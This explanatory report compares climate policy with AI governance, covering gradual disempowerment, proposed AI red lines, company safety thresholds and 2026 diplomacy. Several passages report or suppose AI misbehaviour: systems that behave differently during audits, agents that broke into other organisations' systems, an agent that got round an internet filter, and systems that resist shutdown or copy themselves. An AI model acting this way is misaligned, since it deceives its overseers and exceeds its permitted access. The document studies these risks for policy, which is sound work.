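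Competition also makes restraint expensive. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* points out that without federal rules no American AI company has an incentive to slow down, and a steelmaker that pays for cleaner production faces the same problem. The harm comes long after the benefits, and often to somebody else. A company that lays off its translators saves money this year, but the resulting shortage of people who can check a translation may take a decade to appear.

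Climate change is sometimes called a "super wicked" problem, which eCampusOntario's *Wicked Problems* defines as one where time matters, no institution exists to resolve it, and the people trying to resolve it also cause it. Disempowerment fits this description well, because the officials who might limit delegation to AI use AI in their own work. The comparison fails where a tool borrowed from climate policy depends on something that only the climate has.

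### A harm that weakens the people who respond

Warming from 1°C to 2°C would damage crops and cities, but it would not directly make legislators worse at measuring the temperature or judging whether it was too high. Disempowerment by AI could directly impair their judgement, because it consists partly of people losing the skill and authority to decide.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what developers, governments and other institutions can do to understand, monitor and stop them. They write it as capability minus control, though they acknowledge that neither has an agreed measure. The gap widens when capability grows faster than control. Gradual disempowerment could also widen it even if capability stood still, because control would shrink as officials lost their skills.

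The best reply is that warming can weaken the response too. Laybourn, Evans and Dyke (2023) argue in *Derailment risk* that societies have limited labour, money and attention for cutting emissions, adapting and restoring ecosystems, and that climate damage uses some of these up. Extreme heat makes workers less productive, and failed harvests can cause poverty, migration and bans on food exports. If the damage uses up too many of these resources, emissions cuts slow and the damage gets worse. Past some point, people might no longer be able to stabilise the climate.

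Laybourn and colleagues built a conceptual model, using published research to decide whether each link helps or hinders climate action, but they did not estimate how strong the links are. They could not settle the direction of the link for political support. A flood can persuade voters to demand action, while migration and inequality can fuel authoritarian nationalism that makes cooperation harder.

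In a University of Exeter announcement, Laybourn compares derailment to sailors who become so overwhelmed by a storm that they can't navigate. Those sailors know they are in a storm, and a government that has spent its budget on flood relief knows the money is gone. But ministers who had lost most of their influence to AI systems might not realize it. They might think they were governing better than ever, because services were quicker and the reports they received were clearer.

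Climate governance therefore can't take a capable government for granted either, but the problem is worse for AI, especially for plans that rely on later correction. When governments agreed at Cancún to review the 2°C goal, they could assume that delegates in 2015 would be at least as able to judge the evidence as they were. Nobody can safely assume the same about the people reviewing delegation to AI in 2040.

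### Indicators that people can game

Unlike the atmosphere, institutions react to the measurements used to judge them. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every benefit decision that an AI system drafts. An agency with 480 claims a day could comply by hiring one clerk, who would have one minute per claim in an eight-hour day. The official human approval rate would be 100%, but the clerk would have almost no influence over any decision.

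AI systems might adapt as well. Grey and Segerie list deception as a dangerous capability and define it as systematically misrepresenting information when it brings some advantage. A system that could recognise an audit might refer difficult cases to human staff only during the audit. A related problem is that researchers already use AI models to rate how much work people could delegate, or have delegated, to AI. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that using AI models to evaluate other models could create feedback loops that nobody can forecast in detail.

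Forecasts can also change what they predict. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that estimate house prices, whose estimates influence what buyers pay and so affect later estimates. Predictions that AI will take over an occupation could likewise help bring that about by discouraging people from training for it. A forecast of 2°C of warming doesn't itself warm the air, although it may change how much people emit.

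The strongest reply is that climate policy has been gamed too. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory test and cut nitrogen oxide emissions only during the test. The European Union later added tests on real roads. Regulators can respond to gaming by measuring something that is harder to fake. A surprise reversal test does this for delegation, because an agency that lacks trained staff can't use them to clear a backlog.

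Climate researchers can check reported emissions against the carbon dioxide in the air, but if every agency exaggerated its staff's influence, no physical record would show it.

Kolt and colleagues see some advantage in open-ended standards, which let regulators respond to things that no rule anticipated. A vague standard is also harder to game than a percentage, which is a point in favour of the kind of wording that governments chose in 1992. But a regulator can easily put off applying a standard when it is unclear what evidence would trigger it. Kolt and colleagues note that nobody can tell what information the European Union would need before adding a system to the high-risk list in its AI Act.

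### Could a peaceful loss of power be good?

Hardly anyone argues that 4°C of warming would be good for the world, but some people argue that humanity could lose most of its relative power to AI without anything having gone wrong. One of them is Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects that even AI systems whose goals differ from people's will probably be conscious and share human moral concepts. He thinks favouring human values over theirs is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. He would be happy to give AI systems some control over the future, just as parents let their children take over without insisting that they share every value.

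Barnett distinguishes a violent takeover, which he condemns, from a gradual transfer of power through law and trade. He compares the gradual transfer to the industrial revolution, when the aristocracy lost relative power but many aristocrats grew richer and most other people gained a great deal. He expects people to live as retirees do now, on investments and state payments, with the law protecting their property. He also thinks that delaying AI would lead to more deaths, because AI could speed up medical research.

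Barnett complains that writers on disempowerment conflate the two outcomes. In a discussion of the paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he objected that it could show that a broad range of outcomes was likely and then imply that they were all bad. The paper's author replied that he had mainly meant permanent oppression or extinction, and that both outcomes would be significant even though they differ ethically. Kulveit and colleagues do distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, so Barnett's argument directly challenges their claim that relative disempowerment alone would be an enormous loss.

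One answer to Barnett is that the transfer would not stay harmless. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says people would be unlikely to survive for long once AI systems controlled a growing share of the world's resources. It gives no mechanism for this, but some arithmetic suggests one. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth and AI systems own 10%, and that human wealth grows by 3% a year while AI wealth grows by 6%. After about 153 years, the shares have reversed. People are 92 times richer than at the start, as Barnett would expect. But if the price of land has risen in line with total wealth, they can afford only about a ninth as much land as before.

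People who already owned land could keep it for as long as the law protected them, so their security would depend on who controls the law. Barnett points out that the law protects people today even though each of them is far weaker than everyone else combined. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that this protection has depended partly on states needing their people. The history of the aristocrats shows that a group in decline can do well, but it offers little assurance, since many British families kept their estates while the Russian nobility lost theirs after 1917.

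Others accept Barnett's impartial standpoint but reject his conclusion. AI systems might have values that are worse than human ones by any impartial standard. Nobody knows whether they are or will be conscious, and if they never become conscious, a future run for their benefit would benefit no one. The comparison with children is also weak, because children inherit human needs and grow up among people, while companies train AI systems as products to sell.

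Barnett may still be right about some transfers. The most useful answer to him is the narrower one that people should avoid making the transfer irreversible while they know so little about what they would be giving up and to whom. Someone who thinks Barnett may be right could accept that, although Barnett could reply that the caution itself would lead to deaths.

Climate policy also had disputes about values, and Nordhaus himself came to prefer a path with well over 2°C of warming. Governments still agreed on 2°C because nearly all of them wanted less warming than they were heading for. A focal point helps parties coordinate only if they want to coordinate. If some governments regard the loss of human influence as progress, governments will not agree on a minimum level of influence just because the number is well chosen, and a rule against irreversible delegation is likely to attract more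 support.

### Decades against months

After the first World Climate Conference in 1979, governments took 36 years to agree on a treaty with temperature goals. The Ethics Centre contrasts more than forty years of work on climate institutions with a few underfunded AI safety institutes.

In the six months to August 2026, the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% to 26%. Even if that figure overstates the change, climate institutions work too slowly to keep up with a change of that kind. The IPCC needed about three years to produce its report on 1.5°C after governments asked for it, and countries submit new pledges under the Paris Agreement every five years. A report on automated AI research that took three years would be long out of date when it was published.

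Experts also misjudge what AI will be able to do. Kolt and colleagues recall that the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, to resist AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved 2% of them. OpenAI's o3 then solved more than 25%, and later models have solved a much larger share. Researchers revise their estimates of carbon budgets too, but the relationship between emissions and warming does not change during negotiations.

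But AI can become more capable without humans losing influence at the same rate. Anthropic is probably among the fastest adopters of AI, while a tax office has to change contracts, laws and habits before it can delegate its work to AI. Staff also take time to lose their skills. Governments may therefore have longer to act than the capability figures suggest, though competition could shorten that time.

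The faster onset of AI risk might make it politically easier to address. Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems*, compared the two risks on eight attributes, including scientific certainty, path dependence and cost. He found that climate change involves a clearer conflict between generations and concluded that it might be harder to govern. Cutting emissions requires today's voters to make sacrifices for people who will be alive in 2100, whereas limiting delegation to AI may protect the voters themselves.

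Governments have dealt with a global danger quickly before. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and countries adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It helped that a few companies made the chemicals responsible.

### A few developers and billions of users

AI development involves few major actors, and in this respect it resembles the ozone problem more than the climate problem. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI laboratories and one or two dozen states that matter. The laboratories also depend on scarce equipment from a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips they use, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines needed to print the most advanced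 ones. A few governments could limit large training projects by controlling who gets the chips.

Fossil fuels have bottlenecks too, since a few dozen companies and states produce most of the world's coal, oil and gas. But many countries have deposits, and exporters have repeatedly blocked agreements to move away from fossil fuels. Controlling chips looks easier, at least while so few companies can make them.

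This advantage applies much more to new AI systems than to delegation. Most cars would soon stop if every oil well closed, but if every laboratory stopped developing new models, firms could keep handing work to existing ones, many of which are free to download and modify. The Conversation's *AI is moving fast* (2025), by three media researchers at the University of Sydney, describes online communities that adapt AI models for purposes their developers never intended. Reddit users began making pornographic deepfakes in 2017, and governments started regulating them only in 2019.

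AI development may also become less concentrated. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI, a research centre, who say that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They also want societies to adapt to advanced AI so that it does less harm once it has spread. Where work has been delegated to AI, adapting would include keeping people who can still do it.

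Cheap substitutes for fossil fuels, such as solar panels that undercut coal, are one of the main reasons climate projections have improved, but there may be no cheap substitute for delegating to AI. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, notes that clean technologies can now often win on price, but argues that safe AI is unlikely ever to be cheaper than unsafe AI. Preserving human influence is an even harder problem, because trained staff will probably become more expensive relative to AI as AI improves.

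The essay predicts that AI safety will cost very little compared with rebuilding the world's energy system. That may be true of testing a model before release, but limiting delegation to AI would mean giving up potentially very large savings in almost every industry. *Notes from the other existential risk* adds that restraint is harder to argue for with AI because nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. This comparison understates how much fossil fuels benefited people. Poorer countries resisted limits on their emissions because cheap energy had made other countries rich.

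### How other writers handle the differences

Most writers who compare AI with climate change draw political lessons, which mostly still apply despite the differences between the two problems. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* acknowledges that warming is easier to measure and that AI will probably move faster. It recommends building organisations, relationships with politicians and public support before anyone knows exactly which policies are needed. It describes 1.5 and 2°C as "rallying cries" and predicts that any specific AI limit will be equally arbitrary. This reasonably describes how a campaign works, but a regulator still needs to know what a firm has to do.

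*Notes from the other existential risk* warns against repeating the climate movement's mistakes, such as treating a target as a cliff edge and relying on fear. It cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people worried about AI taking jobs and only 27% about AI systems acting against human wishes. If those figures are typical, gradual disempowerment may be easier to campaign on than a sudden takeover, because it begins with job losses, which people already worry about. Neither essay lists as a difference that the harm may gradually weaken the institutions that have to respond to it.

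The article in The Conversation praises climate governance for keeping the world's attention on a complex risk for three decades, but concedes that it has yet to show it can reduce emissions meaningfully. The article favors a similar framework for AI, without the loopholes and delays. It doesn't explain how governments would keep the worldwide forum and avoid the delays, which came partly from having to get almost everyone to agree.

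Kolt and colleagues address speed and uncertainty more directly, by changing how much evidence a regulator needs before acting. They suggest that regulators could tighten safety standards when early tests indicate a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final results. They reason that the harm from waiting can grow exponentially, while the burden of precaution grows only linearly. If damage doubles every month, a regulator who waits four months faces 16 times as much of it, whereas four months of extra safeguards are only four times the burden of one month.

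This argument is strongest for failures that spread quickly between connected systems, such as a fault in software that runs power grids. It is weaker for gradual disempowerment, because nobody has shown that losses of human influence grow exponentially. Acting early still makes sense there, because officials may be better able to judge the evidence now than later.

Each of the five differences does the most damage to a particular climate device:

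| Difference | Climate device it damages | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The harm can weaken the people who respond | Overshoot and later review | They may no longer be able to judge the change or reverse it |
| People and AI systems adapt to measurement | A single index, such as global temperature | The number can stay good while influence falls |
| Some people would welcome the change | A chosen limit, such as 2°C | A focal point works only for parties that want to coordinate |
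| AI capabilities change within months | Multi-year assessments and five-yearly pledges | The evidence is out of date before governments act on it |
| A few firms develop AI, but billions of people can use it | A carbon-style budget divided among countries | Limits on developers don't cap the use of existing systems |

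## What do proposed AI red lines owe to climate targets?

Most campaigners for international limits on AI want governments to ban particular uses and behaviours outright, and have not looked for an equivalent of the 2°C warming limit. An AI red line is a proposed ban on an AI use or behaviour that its supporters judge too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Campaigners took their ideas mostly from arms control, although red lines and climate targets both separate the tolerable from the intolerable.

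### What the Global Call asks for

The best-known campaign is the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN on 22 September 2025. The campaign's launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reports more than 200 prominent supporters and 70 organisations. By July 2026 the campaign had more than 300 prominent supporters and 90 organisations. Supporters include senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that a treaty would constrain. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign.

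It demands that governments reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and have them operational by then, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

Some of the campaign's example red lines concern how people use AI. These would ban giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons, using weapons that kill without meaningful human control, or using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Others concern what AI systems can do. These would ban systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them. The campaign endorses none of these in particular and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

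The campaign says any treaty should have a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can carry out, and an independent oversight body. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations.

The organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months and report that the same six kinds of risk came up independently in each: loss of control, offensive hacking, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, harm to children, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is weaker evidence of consensus than it sounds, because one campaign convened all six and asked people which dangers were bad enough to ban.

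Gradual disempowerment is not one of the six. The nearest is loss of control, which usually means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, but people can also lose influence to systems that do exactly what their operators want. The Call's opening text warns of mass unemployment, but none of its example red lines covers it.

### Borrowed from arms control

The Global Call names eight international agreements to show that red lines are possible, but neither the 1992 climate convention nor the Paris Agreement is among them. Five of the eight are weapons treaties, covering nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons, chemical weapons, landmines and the prohibition of nuclear weapons. The other three are the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a UN declaration on human cloning, and the High Seas Treaty. The launch statement mentions only biological weapons and cloning. The campaign's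 model for verification is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

Some of the people who signed the Call came from climate policy, including Jean Jouzel and Riccardo Valentini, who both held senior positions in the IPCC, and Brice Lalonde, a former French environment minister. They are a few of the 300 signatories, and their support doesn't show that climate policy shaped the idea.

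Arms control is a more useful precedent for the campaign than the Paris Agreement, because the campaign wants enforcement. The body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Paris Agreement has no penalty for a country that misses its pledge.

The list of precedents still makes them look stronger than they are. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The cloning declaration isn't binding. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 nuclear ban, which the campaign praises as proof that smaller countries can make binding rules without the great military powers. An AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same gap, because most leading developers work there.

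The Montreal Protocol has the closest connection to climate policy, and it began as a limit rather than a ban. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and three years later they agreed to phase them out completely. They could do this because companies found substitutes.

Like the 1992 climate convention, the campaign for AI red lines asks governments to accept the principle first and settle the content afterwards. It describes red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree, much as Jaeger and Jaeger defend 2°C as a point on which states can converge. It also sets a deadline, which the convention failed to do. But it allowed 15 months for an agreement with definitions and enforcement, while the climate negotiators needed about 18 months for a treaty that left "dangerous" undefined.

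### Banning an act and capping a total

Governments have never agreed on how to divide a carbon budget, and that dispute has delayed climate policy longer than any other. A ban avoids this dispute because it prohibits the activity for everyone. A single violation breaches the ban, and inspectors can identify who committed it.

Prohibiting specific acts works when each act is dangerous by itself. If one country lets an AI system launch nuclear missiles, it endangers everyone. But suppose 200 agencies each hand another 2% of their decisions to AI every year. After 25 years AI makes half of their decisions, even though no agency did anything in any one year that a sensible treaty would have prohibited.

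A treaty could instead forbid delegating work to AI when people could not take it back. But agencies may all need the same few trained people to take work back, so the ban would in effect limit the total work they could delegate, and governments would again have to measure a total and divide it up.

Some of the campaign's examples are also matters of degree. One would prohibit AI systems that are more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations. Another covers systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Someone would have to decide what counts as a large population and measure how fast defenders can fix flaws.

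The campaign's entry on children comes closest to addressing a slow harm. The campaign notes that harm to children can be cumulative and hard to see at first, so it calls for mandatory assessments before release and continuous monitoring afterwards, in addition to a ban.

Two of the examples would protect some human influence anyway. A ban on AI control of nuclear weapons reserves one decision for people, however good AI becomes at making it. The rule that people must be able to shut a system down would also help, but only against systems that resist shutdown or have no off switch, so it would not help a country that could no longer run its payments without AI.

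### Proposals that do copy Paris

Some writers want to use climate diplomacy as a model. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, the former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio compares AI's progress to a steep curve and society's capacity to absorb it to a gentle slope. She admires the Paris Agreement for its voluntary commitments, regular updates, reliable measurement and broad participation. Because rival powers don't trust one another over AI, she would add the testing, limits and verification used in nuclear control.

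Her agreement would include common definitions of the most advanced models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reporting, and independent testing of systems that could affect areas such as cybersecurity or military decisions. Technical bodies would review these rules, and political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments.

Palacio takes the Paris Agreement's procedure but not the temperature goal it depends on. UNEP can add up countries' climate pledges, compare the total with a path to 1.5°C, and report the shortfall in tonnes. If one country promised to test its AI models and another promised to report accidents, nobody could add the two promises together or measure the shortfall. Her slope includes people's ability to tell "assistance from dependency", which is close to the concern about gradual disempowerment, but none of her proposed measures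 would track that ability.

*Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, an early 2025 article in Harvard International Review, is more sceptical of the model. It suggests that Kyoto's collectively negotiated targets probably kept some major emitters away, while the Paris Agreement attracted almost every country by letting each choose its own target. The tradeoff is that countries must submit a pledge but have no legal duty to achieve it. Governments can promise too little, and they hesitate to criticise others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures.

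The article adds that the United States and China may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on climate, because each worries that rules would help the other. It says a broad treaty could still have symbolic value, but that most experts who compare the two fields would rather copy the IPCC than a climate treaty.

The UN has since done roughly that. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose reports, like the IPCC's, are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. UN secretary-general António Guterres says the panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).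 Short briefs should suit AI better than the IPCC's multi-year assessments.

The Global Call proposes that the panel set out a scientific consensus on clear and verifiable red lines. The IPCC declined a similar task when it left governments to decide what counts as "dangerous". The panel could assess whether inspectors could detect a violation, which is a scientific question. Whether the violation is intolerable is a value judgement, and scientists who made it would be open to the same criticism as the team behind the planetary boundaries.

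### Have the companies' thresholds held?

AI companies already have their own thresholds, and the Global Call cites them as evidence that red lines can work. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated", would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds.

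The leading companies have largely kept their promise to publish safety policies of this kind, and METR counted twelve companies with one by 2025. It is harder to judge whether they have acted on them as promised, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are adequate.

OpenAI provided the first major test. Its Preparedness Framework ranks dangerous abilities as High or Critical. When a model's hacking ability is Critical, the framework tells OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards good enough for that level. In 2026 its GPT-6 Astra model reached that level. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, and reports by Reuters, Axios, AFP and the Press Trust of India give this sequence:

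| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Started the largest run |
| 1 September | Classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for hacking |
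| 3 September | Began releasing Astra to selected customers |
| Late September | Paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models after an agent got round an internet filter |

OpenAI halted some development, but it resumed its largest run four days before formally classifying Astra as Critical, and it began releasing the model two days after the classification. This may have complied with the framework, because the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate standards, and no one outside the company has to approve them.

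OpenAI justified the release by pointing to its controls on access. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full ability. These limits may be enough to stop most criminals from misusing Astra. They do less to prevent a model from attacking something on its own initiative while OpenAI is training or testing it.

It is also unclear how much of the delay the threshold caused. In July OpenAI had discovered that a swarm of its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gave it reason to stop and improve its controls even without a threshold. The widest pause, in late September, followed another incident. Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so the company was revising the rules at about the time it had to apply them.

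Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had pledged that the company would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that a new version, effective from 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

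Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments faced the same problem, which is a serious argument against expecting much from any company acting alone. But this reasoning also means that the pledge to pause no longer applies in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners, and Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is.

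Even so, the company said in August 2026 that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. As at OpenAI, these pauses came after its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

A red line on a particular use held up better. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War that ruled out using its models for domestic mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. The Global Call notes that the company refused to drop those limits in early 2026. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to uphold the same limits. A company can refuse one use and keep developing its models, but it could lose its place in the market if it paused for long.

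So far, AI companies' thresholds have led to extra safeguards and delays of a few weeks, but they haven't clearly prevented a company from developing a model it wanted. They improve on the Paris temperature goals by specifying what a particular company must do when it reaches a threshold. Their main weakness is that the same company can change those requirements. An international red line would remove that power, which is the best argument for the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

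### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The campaign set out two ways for governments to start by the end of 2026 without finishing a treaty. The UN General Assembly could begin work on a resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries could issue a joint statement launching negotiations on a binding treaty.

It hoped that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum open to every country, would help define the red lines at its July meeting in Geneva. The forum evidently reached no agreement on them, since Guterres was still asking governments in November to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). The title of a Brookings briefing on that summer's meetings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), points to one obstacle.

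Smaller groups of countries have gone further than the UN as a whole. On 21 September Finland and Norway launched a call, endorsed by 22 political leaders, for control of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. They want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also want UN members to consider creating a body that would write standards, make it possible to check compliance, and convene governments once an AI system passed certain capability thresholds.

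That last idea is an agreed trigger, and climate policy has few of those. But the call doesn't specify the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, and it would oblige governments only to meet. Neither the United States nor China was listed as a supporter.

France followed on 9 November with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Developers also agree to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews (2026), but there is no timetable or penalty.

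Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, initially signed the Paris Call. The United States took part in the discussion but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The declaration sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, which helps to run the Global Call, said the declaration lacked teeth. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

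Washington prefers promises from the companies. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes it as "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it. Trump has since said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, in remarks that VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.)

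In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents. Each government announced the dialogue under a different name. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing called it an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Before the November round in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims included sharing good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

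Bessent later said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this, so it's hard to know what either country has accepted. The agreement would extend a 2024 understanding between the two governments that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The red line with the best support from both powers is a limit on delegating decisions to AI, but it covers only one kind of decision, and neither government has offered a way to check it.

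Autonomous weapons offered the best chance of a binding rule, because governments had been discussing them for more than a decade and Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), nearly 100 countries at a UN conference in Geneva in November wanted binding rules quickly. The United States, Russia and Israel objected, and the conference could decide only by consensus.

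The delegates settled for two more years of talks on a possible accord, which may not be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" while admitting that others might view it less favorably (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). Within days, COP31 broke down under the same consensus rule, which makes a ban as easy to block as a temperature limit, though a ban may be easier to define.

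Governments will almost certainly miss the Global Call's deadline. With less than a month left, they have no agreed list of red lines, no mandate to negotiate one and no body to enforce it. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged governments to develop their risk framework within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)), a longer timetable than the campaign's, and he leaves office at the end of December. A group of willing countries could still meet the campaign's minimum by announcing treaty negotiations before the deadline, but the declarations they have signed so far don't commit them to do so.

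The delay may matter more for some red lines than for others. The campaign chose 2026 partly because of forecasts, including one in which experts' median estimate was that AI systems would be able to copy themselves and spread across the internet by 2027. If that is right, a treaty that governments start negotiating in 2027 would come too late to stop companies from developing such systems, but a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons would be useful whenever it arrived.

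Countries that want stricter rules can make compliance a condition of market access, which doesn't need American or Chinese consent. Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. The European Union already bans some uses of AI in its own market, so it could apply further red lines there without waiting for a global treaty.
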